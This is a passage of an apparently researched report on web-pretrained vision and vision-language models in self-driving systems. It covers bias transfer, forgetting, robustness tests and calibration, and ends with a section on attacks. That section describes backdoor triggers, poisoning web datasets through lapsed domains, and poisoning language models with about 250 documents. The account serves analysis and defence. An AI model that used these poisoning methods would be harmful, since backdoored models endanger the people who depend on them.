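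Suppose nearly all the pedestrians in a carmaker's footage are on zebra crossings. The detector may learn to rely on the stripes, and starting from a larger web model probably won't prevent that. A small set of pictures chosen to break the link between pedestrians and stripes might. Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed this with a collection of celebrity portraits in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so models use gender as a clue to hair colour. They paired portraits of women with copies edited to have the other hair colour. Fine-tuning CLIP on 64 of these pictures produced a more robust model than fine-tuning it on the whole collection. Models trained from scratch needed many more edited pictures to reach similar accuracy, so the small set worked largely because CLIP was already pretrained.

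Pretraining and balanced data also seem to fix different mistakes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared two models on satellite images, one pretrained and one whose final layer they had retrained on data balanced across world regions. The two models corrected errors on largely different images, and combining the methods corrected most of the errors in both sets.

### When does an inherited bias survive?

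The biases above came from the fine-tuning data. To follow one that came from pretraining, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, planted it themselves. They added a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, pretrained a network on the result, then fine-tuned it for other tasks on pictures without squares. Afterwards, adding the square to a test picture often made the network misclassify something it had just got right. The effect was weaker when they trained all the layers than when they froze everything except the last. It didn't depend clearly on how many dog pictures had carried the square, so a rare quirk of the web data could matter too. (An attacker could also plant such a pattern on purpose.)

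They then tried to remove the bias by adding squares to random pictures in the fine-tuning data, so that the square no longer predicted anything. This worked when they trained all the layers, but some of the bias remained when they froze the encoder.

Fine-tuning also failed to remove biases that came from the content of the original images rather than from marks added to them. Salman and colleagues pretrained a network on images of cats and dogs in which only the dogs appeared with people, then fine-tuned it on images without people. Even when they fine-tuned every layer, the network was still more likely to predict "dog" when a person was present. A standard ImageNet network associates yellow circles with tennis balls, and it remained sensitive to yellow circles after fine-tuning on a dataset that contains no tennis balls, whereas a network trained from scratch on that dataset was not sensitive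 to them.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They pretrained a network to tell men from women, which gave it an extreme gender bias, and then fine-tuned it on 1,024 portraits to recognise other attributes. For seven of the 11 attributes, the network ended up no more biased than networks pretrained on more neutral tasks. The bias carried over most strongly for bags under the eyes, but even that difference disappeared with about 4,096 portraits.

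They could also reduce bias by changing the mix of pictures in the fine-tuning data. In one experiment, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes in that data, and a network pretrained without labels wrongly classified men as having eye bags 46 percentage points more often than women. Raising the women's share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points without reducing accuracy. Raising it to 40% cut the gap to 5 points but slightly reduced accuracy.

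Changing the fine-tuning data also helped with underrepresentation. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned two networks, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other on the geographically more varied GeoDE, to recognise household objects from Dollar Street. With 128 fine-tuning pictures, about 13 of them from Dollar Street, the ImageNet network scored 8.4% and the GeoDE network 13.1%. Replacing about 13 of the other pictures with Dollar Street ones raised the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%. All these scores are far too low for practical use, but the added Dollar Street pictures helped more than pretraining on GeoDE did.

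Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion because they froze layers. That fits the yellow square. It doesn't fit the dogs, where the bias survived training of every layer. There the fine-tuning pictures contained no people, so nothing contradicted the bias, just as nothing in the sunny city contradicted the fog weight. The two papers are compatible once both conditions are taken into account:

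| Fine-tuning data | Encoder frozen | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading feature never appears | Bias survives | Bias survives, sometimes weaker |
| Feature appears without its misleading link | Bias partly survives | Bias shrinks or disappears, given enough pictures |

Fine-tuning can sometimes remove an inherited flaw even when the pretrained layers are frozen. Wang and Russakovsky cite an earlier study that overcame misleading correlations by retraining only the last layer, on about 130,000 portraits. This can work if the embedding already contains the right information and the last layer only has to learn to use it.

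A carmaker has far more than 4,096 pictures of traffic lights, with labels or driver behaviour that depend on the colour. If CLIP's training had taught an encoder to ignore that colour, training every layer on such footage should largely repair the flaw. Fine-tuning is less likely to repair a flaw that concerns wheelchair users or overturned lorries, which may appear in only a handful of clips. Wang and Russakovsky also knew which bias they were correcting, whereas a carmaker can rebalance its data only against flaws that somebody has thought of.

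### Full fine-tuning can damage good features

Training every layer is the surest way to remove a flaw, but it can also change the encoder's useful features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can make a model worse in unfamiliar conditions.

A small invented example shows the mechanism. An encoder's reading for a pedestrian is b₁ in clear weather and b₂ in fog, and a final layer multiplies that reading by v. The correct output is 1 in both cases. Pretraining set both b₁ and b₂ to the correct value, 1, but the final layer is new and starts at v = 0. The driving data contain only clear weather.

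If developers train only the final layer, v rises to 1 and both outputs are correct. If they train all the layers, v and b₁ rise together until their product is 1, while b₂ stays fixed. With very small training steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, so b₁ ends at about 1.27 and v at about 0.79. The clear-weather output is then 1.27 × 0.79 ≈ 1, but the output in fog is only 0.79. Training all the layers therefore gives a worse result in fog than training only the final layer, even though the pretrained features were perfect for both conditions.

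Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Their remedy is to train the final layer first and all the layers afterwards. In the example, v has already reached 1 when the second stage begins, so there is no error left to push b₁ out of place. They compared the three methods with CLIP and other pretrained encoders, using ten tests that differed from the fine-tuning data:

| What they trained | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
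|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Final layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Final layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Stopping the training early didn't solve the problem. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point that scored best on the shifted tests, training all layers reached 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for training only the final layer.

Training all layers did better than training only the final one on the two shifted tests that most resembled the fine-tuning data. So a company that tests its cars in the city where it filmed its training data may see only the benefits of full fine-tuning, and discover the drawbacks when it expands to another city. Full fine-tuning can also do better when the pretrained features are poor, because there is less in them worth preserving.

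### Averaging the old and new weights

Another remedy from the same period mixes the model from before fine-tuning with the one from after. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, take a weighted average of every parameter:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ and θ₁ are the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, and α sets the mixture. Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces a useless network. It works here because the fine-tuned network started from the pretrained one and stayed fairly close to it.

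Fine-tuning a large CLIP model on ImageNet raised its accuracy there from 76.6% to 86.2%, but lowered its average accuracy on five tests under distribution shift from 73.4% to 68.6%. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models equally (α = 0.5) produced a model that scored higher than both, with 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted tests. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single model.

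Wortsman and colleagues also compared two learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The resulting ImageNet scores were only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy on the shifted tests differed by as much as 8 points. Developers who choose training settings by their results on familiar roads could therefore miss large differences in how models perform under other conditions.

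Averaging pulls weights back toward their original values, whether those values were useful or harmful. If foggy footage had corrected the fog weight in the first example from −2 to 0, the half-and-half mixture would put it back to −1. Wortsman and colleagues warn that their method may carry over the harms of the original model. They tested only image classification, so their results don't show whether averaging would help a system that has to locate objects or plan a path.

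### Do driving models remember what they learned from the web?

Developers now fine-tune whole VLMs for driving, and early evidence suggests that these forget a good deal. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, collected 1,000 road scenes with rare contents, such as animals or debris, and asked models to name the objects a driver should notice. Another language model judged each answer, giving 1 point for an object that the model clearly perceived, half a point for a vague mention and 0 for a miss. Retention is then a simple ratio:

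retention = average score after fine-tuning / average score before

Published driving models retained between 30% and 74%. The best of them, RecogDrive-8B, answered traffic questions slightly better than the general model it came from (45.5 points against 42.4), but its score on rare objects fell from 55.2 to 41.3. In one scene it overlooked kerbs and rocks that the general model had recognised, and its planned path was unsafe. An ordinary driving benchmark could easily show the improvement on traffic questions without revealing the decline on rare objects.

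Mao and colleagues also compared ways of fine-tuning the same small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. One was LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Another was their own adapter, which also freezes the VLM but switches between several small add-ons depending on the scene and the question.

| Version | Rare objects | Traffic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.8 | 28.7 |
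| All layers trained | 23.6 | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 22.3 |
| Adapter of Mao and colleagues | 29.0 | 41.0 |

LoRA lost about as much as full training, so leaving the original weights unchanged does not guarantee that the model will still use what they contain. The adapter did best of the three, but its rare-object score still fell by a fifth, and its inventors also designed the test.

The test grades written answers, not driving. A model that has learned to answer briefly may not mention a rock that it still detects, which would make the forgetting look worse than it is. Mao and colleagues checked that different judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that brief answers lowered the scores.

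Research on robots supports the same conclusion. *MAPS* (2025) summarises earlier findings that training on robot actions blurred the depth information in a DINOv2 encoder and led models to attend to irrelevant parts of unfamiliar scenes. Its method keeps each layer close to its pretrained weights, with tighter limits on the vision layers than on those that produce actions. The simplest protection is to freeze the whole VLM and train only the part that outputs actions. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) notes that this preserves all the earlier knowledge but makes the robot worse at its task. It also describes a compromise in which the VLM learns from simplified action codes, but training corrections from the precise movement controller are blocked before they reach it.

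Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, blame the forgetting on the difference between web data and robot data. They describe the robot's movements in ordinary language, which is closer to the VLM's pretraining data, and report that LoRA is then enough to prevent the forgetting. Waymo's EMMA also outputs its path as text, so it might benefit in the same way. But the driving data of Mao and colleagues already consisted of written questions and answers, and fine-tuning with LoRA still lowered the rare-object score by a third, so putting the data into words probably isn't sufficient.

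Alibaba's Qwen team used two methods to limit forgetting in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a driving model built on its general VLM Qwen3.5-4B. The team first tried to read three-dimensional structure from the frozen VLM, with limited success, so it had to train the encoder and language model as well. It included general pictures and text as 31% of that training mixture, then froze the VLM while it trained the planner. The team reports that the model largely kept its general abilities, which it wanted partly so that one model could drive the car and also talk to the passengers. However, good scores on general questions don't establish that the model can still detect a rock in the road, which is the loss Mao and colleagues measured. General training data can also restore inherited flaws along with knowledge, such as a tendency to ignore things that captions rarely mention.

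*Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) presents a successor to weight averaging that merges the parameters of a finished robot model with those of its original VLM to restore lost abilities without further training. Both methods assume that the original VLM is worth restoring.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) seems to contradict all this. It finds that large pretrained robot models forget little when they learn new tasks in sequence, provided they occasionally train on a small sample of old data. Both findings can be true, because remembering earlier robot tasks is different from remembering web knowledge. The paper also recommends making better use of knowledge that survives inside a model's embeddings, which suggests that a drop in performance need not mean the knowledge has gone. RecogDrive may still represent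 the rocks somewhere in its network, but that helps only if the car's planned path goes round them.

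## How do web-trained models perform when tested on driving?

Web-trained image features help a small driving model cope much better with an unfamiliar season, time of day or street, at least in a simulator. Vision-language models (VLMs) seem weaker at answering questions about road scenes, partly because they often rely on the wording of the question and make little use of the picture. These findings are compatible because keeping a car in its lane for a few seconds takes less understanding than deciding what to do at a junction. Gal's red-light case remains largely untested, because the most favourable experiment didn't score traffic lights.

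### Steering through unfamiliar conditions

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained small driving policies in a simulator called VISTA and then changed the conditions. Each policy is a network that turns a camera image into a steering angle and a throttle setting. VISTA redraws real recordings from the simulated car's position, so the view shifts when the car steers. This makes the test closed-loop, meaning the model's actions affect the images it receives next, whereas in an open-loop test the recording plays on regardless of the model's output.

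For the main comparison, all the training footage showed rural roads on dry summer days with other cars present. The tests changed up to three of these conditions, such as by moving the car to a city, changing the season, adding rain or snow, switching to night, or replacing the other cars with animals. One policy learned to drive directly from pixels. Three others each used frozen features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2 (a model that links an image encoder to a language model), so only a small network on top learned to drive.

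| What the policy worked from | Mean success | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 57.2% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 17 ms |
| DINO features | 84.0% | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | about 40 ms |
| CLIP features | 86.4% | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | about 67 ms |
| BLIP-2 features | 88.5% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 2,355 ms |

The policy that learned from pixels completed every drive in its training conditions, but a single change to those conditions cut its success rate to 63%. Using pretrained features prevented about two-thirds of the failures. This fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that pretraining helps most with inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data. Captions seem to have contributed little, because DINO learns without them and came within 2.4 points of CLIP. Mallak and Maalouf did not test an encoder pretrained on a large collection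 of driving footage, so their experiment shows that large-scale pretraining helps, but not that web images work better than driving footage.

BLIP-2 gave the best result but took nearly 2.4 seconds per picture, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 33 metres in that time. The same car travels less than a metre while CLIP processes a picture.

The averages also hide the BLIP-2 policy's 60.6% success rate on city streets on a dry summer day, a weak result for conditions that differ from the training footage in only one respect. The policy did better on city streets at night (84.8%) and in the rain (80.7%). Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may bring out useful edges in night scenes. The night and rain recordings may also contain easier streets. Either way, an engineer can't assume that conditions that look easy to a person are easy for the policy.

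Of the common single changes, moving to the city and driving at night lowered performance the most, by an average of about 31% each across all the policies. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by about 10%, and rain by about 7%.

Training on more varied driving footage helped even when the policy already used web-trained features. After Mallak and Maalouf added footage of rural nights and city days, the BLIP-2 policy's success rate rose from 80.7% to 93.1% in a rainy city and from 63.6% to 87.5% in a dry city with animals. It fell by about one point in the original rural setting.

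The amount of footage probably explains only part of the 11.8-point gain that Mallak and Maalouf report for the pixel policy from using 14 recordings instead of five. The five recordings came from spring and the 14 from summer. With summer recordings in both cases, the gain was only 4.8 points (from 52.4% to 57.2%).

### What counted as a successful drive?

Each drive in this experiment lasted 200 steps at 30 frames per second, or 6.7 seconds. The policy succeeded if it reached the end without an event that stopped the simulation. The simulator recorded collisions, departures from the lane or road, and loss of stability, but not running a red light, so a policy could ignore every traffic light and still score 100%. The other road users in the tests were cars or animals, not pedestrians.

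The experiment therefore tests whether a policy can find the road in unfamiliar surroundings. Self-driving cars need to do this, but Gal was worried about a different requirement. Some of the drives must also have been fairly easy, because the simplest network, which used a shrunken and flattened picture, completed 36.9% of them.

A success rate of 88.5% is also less comfortable than it sounds. A minute of driving contains nine such drives. If each went well or badly independently of the others, the chance of getting through the whole minute would be:

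P = 0.885⁹ ≈ 0.33

The assumption is crude, because a car that fails once on a difficult street may well fail there again, and one on an easy street may keep going for a long time. But it shows that the best policy was far from able to drive unaided in these conditions. The comparison with the pixel policy is much more informative than the score.

### Working from damaged pictures

An older study found a similar result in image segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a category such as road or person. In *Segment-Anything Models Achieve Zero-shot Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined CLIP with Segment Anything, a Meta model that outlines objects. They tested the combination on 500 street scenes from Cityscapes, a collection filmed in German and Swiss cities, after adding 19 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and bad weather. Without any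 training on Cityscapes, the combination beat most of the convolutional networks trained on it. Some newer networks trained on Cityscapes did modestly better than the combination.

The Cityscapes result is only partial evidence about web-scraped data, because Segment Anything was trained on 11 million licensed images. It also doesn't measure whether a model can recognise a red light, because Cityscapes labels traffic lights but not their colour.

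*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested whole planners on degraded camera images. In this open-loop test, each planner proposed a path for the next few seconds of a recording, and software checked whether that path would have hit anything. UniAD and VAD are conventional planners without a language model. The researchers rebuilt two published VLM planners, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, on the same VLM and fine-tuned them on driving data, along with a planner of their own. The last column averages the published collision rates for darkness, excess brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur.

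| Planner | Collision rate, clean pictures | Collision rate, damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| VAD | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| DriveVLM | 0.29% | 0.45% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58% | 0.56% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.18% | 0.25% |

Liao and colleagues compare planners by a ratio:

R = (c_damaged / c_clean) × (1 + n_invalid / n_total)

Here c_damaged and c_clean are the collision rates, and the second factor penalises a model for answers that don't contain a usable path. For motion blur, R is about 9.1 for UniAD and 0.93 for OpenEMMA. This almost tenfold gap is misleading because OpenEMMA collided more than four times as often as UniAD on clean pictures, so its collision rate had less room to rise. Comparisons of effective robustness can mislead in the same way. The camera-only version of RoboDriveVLM is better evidence for VLM planners because its collision rate was low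 on both clean and damaged pictures, although its inventors also designed the test.

OpenEMMA's steady results on damaged images could be a bad sign. Besides one front-camera image, the planner receives the car's speed and curvature over the previous five seconds. It could propose a plausible path by continuing that motion and barely using the image, in which case damage to the image would make little difference. A planner that sees well through fog could produce equally steady results, but testing with a blank image would distinguish the two explanations.

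### Answers that don't need the picture

A language prior is a model's tendency to give the answer that usually goes with a question's wording, regardless of what the image shows. Models can easily do this on driving questions because most driving is uneventful. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found that "going straight" was the right answer to about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own movement in DriveLM, a widely used set of driving questions. A model that always gave this answer would get that score without using the images.

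DriveBench is a fairer test, made by resampling DriveLM's questions so that the possible answers were more evenly balanced. It also drops many questions that depend on several frames, and favours ones that GPT-4o had been able to answer from a single picture. Twelve VLMs answered 20,498 questions with clean pictures, with pictures damaged in 15 ways, and with no pictures. Their answers scored about as well without pictures as with clean ones.

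The scoring is part of the explanation. Another language model graded many of the written answers, and advice such as "slow down and watch for pedestrians" sounds sensible at almost any junction. The wording of a question can also contain clues to the answer. Many questions identify a car by its coordinates in the frame, and GPT-4o sometimes inferred which way a car was turning from its position rather than from the way it faced.

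Similar average scores with and without pictures show that a good score on such a test is poor evidence that a model used the pictures. They don't prove that the models ignored the pictures they had, because a model could answer one set of questions correctly with a picture and a different set without it. An engineer who relied on such a score might not notice that a camera had failed. Xie and colleagues found that the models rarely mentioned damage to a picture unless someone asked about it directly.

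Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, asked simpler questions that a program could mark without judging style. They used 520 road pictures to generate 26,788 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. Six open VLMs answered them without extra training on driving. The table gives results for the questions about bad weather.

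| Model | All questions | Right answer is "yes" | Right answer is "no" | Answers that changed with the weather | Negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1% | 76.0% | 46.5% | 13.4% | 36.6% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7% | 67.8% | 65.8% | 39.3% | 48.6% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7% | 43.8% | 85.8% | 28.1% | 43.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 78.3% | 74.5% | 81.5% | 32.6% | 44.2% |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8% | 85.8% | 67.4% | 27.9% | 52.2% |
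| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 79.0% | 34.2% | 73.4% |

PaliGemma and SmolVLM have the same overall score but would fail differently in a car. SmolVLM tends to answer "no" and missed more than half of the cases in which the right answer was "yes". Those are the dangerous mistakes if the question is whether to slow down. Moondream tends to answer "yes" and would slow down for no reason.

All six models did better on night scenes than on clear daytime ones, even though people see better in daylight. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to recommend caution, which is usually the right answer at night but not on a clear day. This would explain why Moondream scored 80.2% at night and 36.6% on clear days, but not why SmolVLM, which tends to say "no", also did better at night. Another possible explanation is that darkness is easy to recognise.

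The fifth column shows how often the models changed their answers when the researchers added fog, rain or snow to clear-weather pictures. The average was 29.2%. This measures sensitivity, not accuracy. Fog should change the answer about headlights but not the answer about whether there is a traffic light ahead, so the right percentage is between 0 and 100. Moondream's 13.4% is still hard to defend, given how often it had recommended precautions on a clear day. The snow scenes are less reliable than the others because the researchers made them with an image generator, which may have altered more than the weather.

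The last column shows that most of these models, like CLIP models, struggle with negation. Rewording a question without changing its meaning left about 80% to 87% of answers unchanged. Adding a "not" should reverse the answer, but most models did little better than chance on these questions, or worse. Qwen2.5-VL reached 73.4%, so the weakness isn't inherent in VLMs, although it scored only 56.8% on a second set of pictures.

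That second set, from the nuScenes driving dataset, asked where other road users were, what they would do next and how the car should respond. Qwen2.5-VL had the best score, 78.8%. It was right on 51.3% of questions with the answer "yes" and on 88.0% of those with the answer "no", so the share of "yes" questions, p, must satisfy:

0.788 = 0.513p + 0.880(1 − p)

This implies that the correct answer was "yes" in about 25% of cases, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 75%, more than five of the six models. Qwen2.5-VL, the sixth, scored only about four points higher than that and missed nearly half of the "yes" cases.

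When Gangisetty and colleagues replaced the picture with a blank one, some models refused to answer some questions, but they often still gave confident driving advice.

When tested on pictures of junctions, some models were much better at recognising things than at judging hazards. The models scored between 78% and 87% on questions about what was visible, such as vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. On questions about hazards, scores ranged from 34.0% for Moondream to 80.9% for InternVL3. Qwen2.5-VL, the best at choosing actions, scored only 56.6% on hazards. Some of this gap may come from the marking, because a program derived the right answers from labels on the pictures, and a careful driver might disagree about what counts as a hazard. There is also no separate score for recognising traffic lights.

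### Glare, fog and misplaced confidence

A model would be safer if its confidence dropped when its visual input was poor, because the car could then slow down or rely on its other sensors. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happens in five models, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which can also answer questions, and Qwen3.5-9B, a larger relative of the model behind Qwen-Drive.

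Adding glare, fog, blur or lens dirt to the pictures barely changed scores on questions adapted from French driving theory tests. Qwen3.5-9B scored 55.8% on clean pictures and between 53.8% and 56.4% on damaged ones. The models may be able to interpret damaged pictures well, or many of the questions may depend more on knowing the rules of the road than on the picture.

Results were different for questions about the number and location of objects. Under glare, Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 42.1% to 29.5%, and Alpamayo 1.5's fell from 50.0% to 45.1%. DriveFusionQA, a model fine-tuned to answer driving questions, scored slightly higher on degraded images than on clean ones (36.4% under glare, 35.3% on clean images). This suggests that its answers did not depend on seeing the scene clearly.

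To measure confidence, Mammen and colleagues used the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |acc_b − conf_b|

The program sorts the N answers into groups by how confident the model was. For each group b, it compares the average confidence, conf_b, with the share of correct answers, acc_b, and weights the difference by the number of answers in the group, n_b. A model that is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident has an error of zero.

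Qwen3.5-9B's calibration error rose from 49.5 points on clean pictures to 63.4 under glare. If the model was overconfident in every group, adding these errors to its accuracy gives its average confidence, which was about 92% on clean pictures and 93% under glare. Its average confidence therefore did not fall even though it lost almost a third of its correct answers, so a car could not rely on a drop in confidence to detect the problem.

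The models may be better at recognising that a picture is damaged than at recognising how the damage affects their answers. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition in which one track used driving questions with damaged pictures. The unmodified starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 81.7% when asked about the damage, and the winning team scored 100%. A developer could use that ability by asking the model about the picture's condition before asking it about the road.

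The winner scored 61.0 out of 100 overall, compared with 43.5 for the starting model. The winning team froze its model's image encoder and trained the later layers, which turn the encoder's output into words. Much of the improvement therefore came from outside the encoder, although the team also began with a different VLM and combined several models' votes. In the final round, the winner did much worse than the starting model on multiple-choice questions about what was in the scene (53.1% against 78.6%). A carmaker that chose a model by its total score could therefore end up with one that is worse at recognizing what is in a scene.

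### The same route in different words

Some driving models also take instructions in ordinary language, which gives them another way to fail. In *ICR-Drive*, Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) tested two of these models, LMDrive and BEVDriver, in the CARLA simulator. They changed only the wording of the instructions and kept the route, weather and traffic the same. For example, they might reword "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" as "Just up ahead, take a left", remove the word "left", or add typing errors. The driving score combines how much of the route was completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences, and a perfect score is 100.

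| Instruction | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, full track | BEVDriver, full track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Reworded | 55.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| Less specific | 55.2 | 60.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Typing errors | 56.0 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 42.8 |

LMDrive's driving was unstable under changes in wording that should make no difference. On short routes, an ordinary rewording of the instructions lowered its score by 15 points. On the full track, rewording and typing errors both raised its score, but typing errors lowered it by 5 points when the altered instructions came from GPT-4o instead of a set of templates.

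The scores for less specific instructions are weaker evidence against the models, because a driver told to "make a turn up ahead" would have to ask which way.

Most of the loss came from unfinished routes rather than more dangerous driving. BEVDriver collected fewer penalties on the full track after its instructions were reworded, but it completed only 45% of the route, down from 60%. A car that stops early has fewer opportunities to hit something, so Hamid and colleagues recommend looking at route completion as well as penalties.

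Liao and colleagues found a related problem with a VLM planner's fixed instructions. When they deleted words from the instructions, as a transmission fault might, the collision rate of their own camera-only planner rose from 0.18% to 1.10%. When they inserted a conversation between people in the car, OpenEMMA failed to produce a usable path in 2,919 of 5,689 frames, while their planner failed in seven. Much of this seems avoidable, because a carmaker can have its navigation software choose from a short list of tested commands, check that the text arrived intact, and keep conversations in the car out of it.

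### Why good steering and poor answers can go together

The favourable and unfavourable results come from different parts of the model. Mallak and Maalouf's policies used the features of each image patch directly. A VLM has to pass those features through a language model to produce words, which can lose or override visual information. Li, Koh and Du likewise found that CLIP's patch features contained information about position that CLIP couldn't match to a caption.

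Mammen and colleagues provide further evidence that VLMs don't use all the information they receive. They used a method that highlights the parts of each picture that the model focuses on, without any further training. On clean pictures, this raised Alpamayo 1.5's score by 7.4 points on driving theory questions and 8.0 points on questions about objects, even though it added no new information to the pictures. But it lowered the model's score by 4.1 points on questions about distances and directions, and some of the other models did worse with it.

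The tasks differ as well. To keep to its lane, a policy has to locate the edges of the road and large objects, which usually remain visible in rain or at dusk. To judge a junction, a model has to find a small light, decide which lane it controls and combine that with what the pedestrians are doing. Mallak and Maalouf also trained each policy on the task they tested, while Gangisetty and colleagues used general VLMs without further training. Training on driving doesn't remove the difference between the tasks, though. Of the five models that Mammen and colleagues tested, the driving-trained Alpamayo 1.5 did best on the questions about objects and worst on those about driving theory.

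The closed-loop simulator result is more convincing evidence that a model uses the camera images than correct answers to questions are. A policy that ignored the camera would leave the road at the first bend, whereas a VLM can answer some questions correctly by repeating what is usually true. However, questions can cover any hazard that someone has photographed, while the simulator tested only what its recordings and rules covered.

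None of these tests both puts a VLM in control of a simulated car and checks whether it stops at red lights for the right reason. Uber's VLADriveBench comes closest, but its traffic-light scores measure what the models wrote, not whether the car stopped.

Most of the models that did badly on questions were small and openly available, with 10 billion parameters or fewer. DriveBench included commercial models, but only from 2025 or earlier, and the largest models of 2026 may well do better. In the RoboSense track, however, the winner used a model with 8 billion parameters and the runner-up used one with 72 billion. Small models are also closer to what will run in a car, so even if a large model did well, the smaller model distilled from it would still need to be tested.

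## Can someone exploit a model's web origins?

Researchers have exploited models' web origins in experiments. They planted hidden triggers by altering a tiny share of a model's training pictures, changed driving decisions with written signs, and designed patterned posters that also misled models they weren't made for. None of these tests used a road vehicle, and they aren't evidence that anyone has attacked one. Written signs are the closest to a practical threat, because printed ones worked on a small robot car. Planted triggers are harder to judge, because no experiment tested whether a trigger planted in web data still works in a driving model built from that data.

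### Altering the training pictures

CLIP is trained to give each picture and its caption similar embeddings, so someone can deliberately shift those embeddings by publishing pictures with false captions. This is called data poisoning. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes two forms. Targeted poisoning makes the trained model misclassify one particular picture. A backdoor attack adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to many training pictures, so that the trained model misclassifies any picture containing it. Backdoors matter more for driving because a car's camera never records exactly the same picture twice, but a sticker with the trigger could be placed on any street.

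Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, measured how many altered pictures each attack needs. They trained CLIP models on 3 million captioned web pictures. With three altered pictures (0.0001% of the set), the model put a chosen picture into a chosen wrong category in 40% of attempts. Attacks using a trigger needed about 300 (0.01%) to succeed half the time. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a benchmark score would not have revealed the problem.

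The trigger largely overrode the rest of the image, which in Gal's terms is a soft invariance chosen by an attacker. Two unrelated images typically had an embedding similarity of about 0.1, but adding the trigger to both raised it to 0.78.

### Getting them into a dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could get altered pictures into a real dataset. LAION-400M and similar datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the addresses are on lapsed domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains can put a different picture behind the old caption. The researchers estimated that control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, would cost no more than $60 a year.

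The researchers tested the effect by swapping 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a CLIP model on it. This changed the model's classification of a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. The $60 estimate makes the attack look a little easier than it is, because a domain's new owner can't change the captions, and the cheapest domains may not have suitable ones. The researchers assumed a budget of $1,000 for this experiment.

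Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this. They searched two datasets for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They found one in CC3M, a set of about 3 million pictures, but its new owner was a domain speculator serving adverts. They found none in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a sample of the domains with changed pictures.

The main defence is to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. Download software can then reject any picture that someone has swapped, but it also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's 408 million pictures had changed enough to alter their embeddings noticeably, so a user who checked strictly could lose almost half the dataset. Carlini and colleagues report that six of the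 ten datasets they studied adopted their recommended checks, but three large datasets published later had no hashes. A hash also offers no protection if the picture was already malicious when the dataset's makers first collected it.

### Do larger datasets dilute the poison?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that attackers don't need more poisoned documents for larger models, at least for text. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the phrase, but 100 were not enough.

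The documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), and the largest model learned from 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share was therefore:

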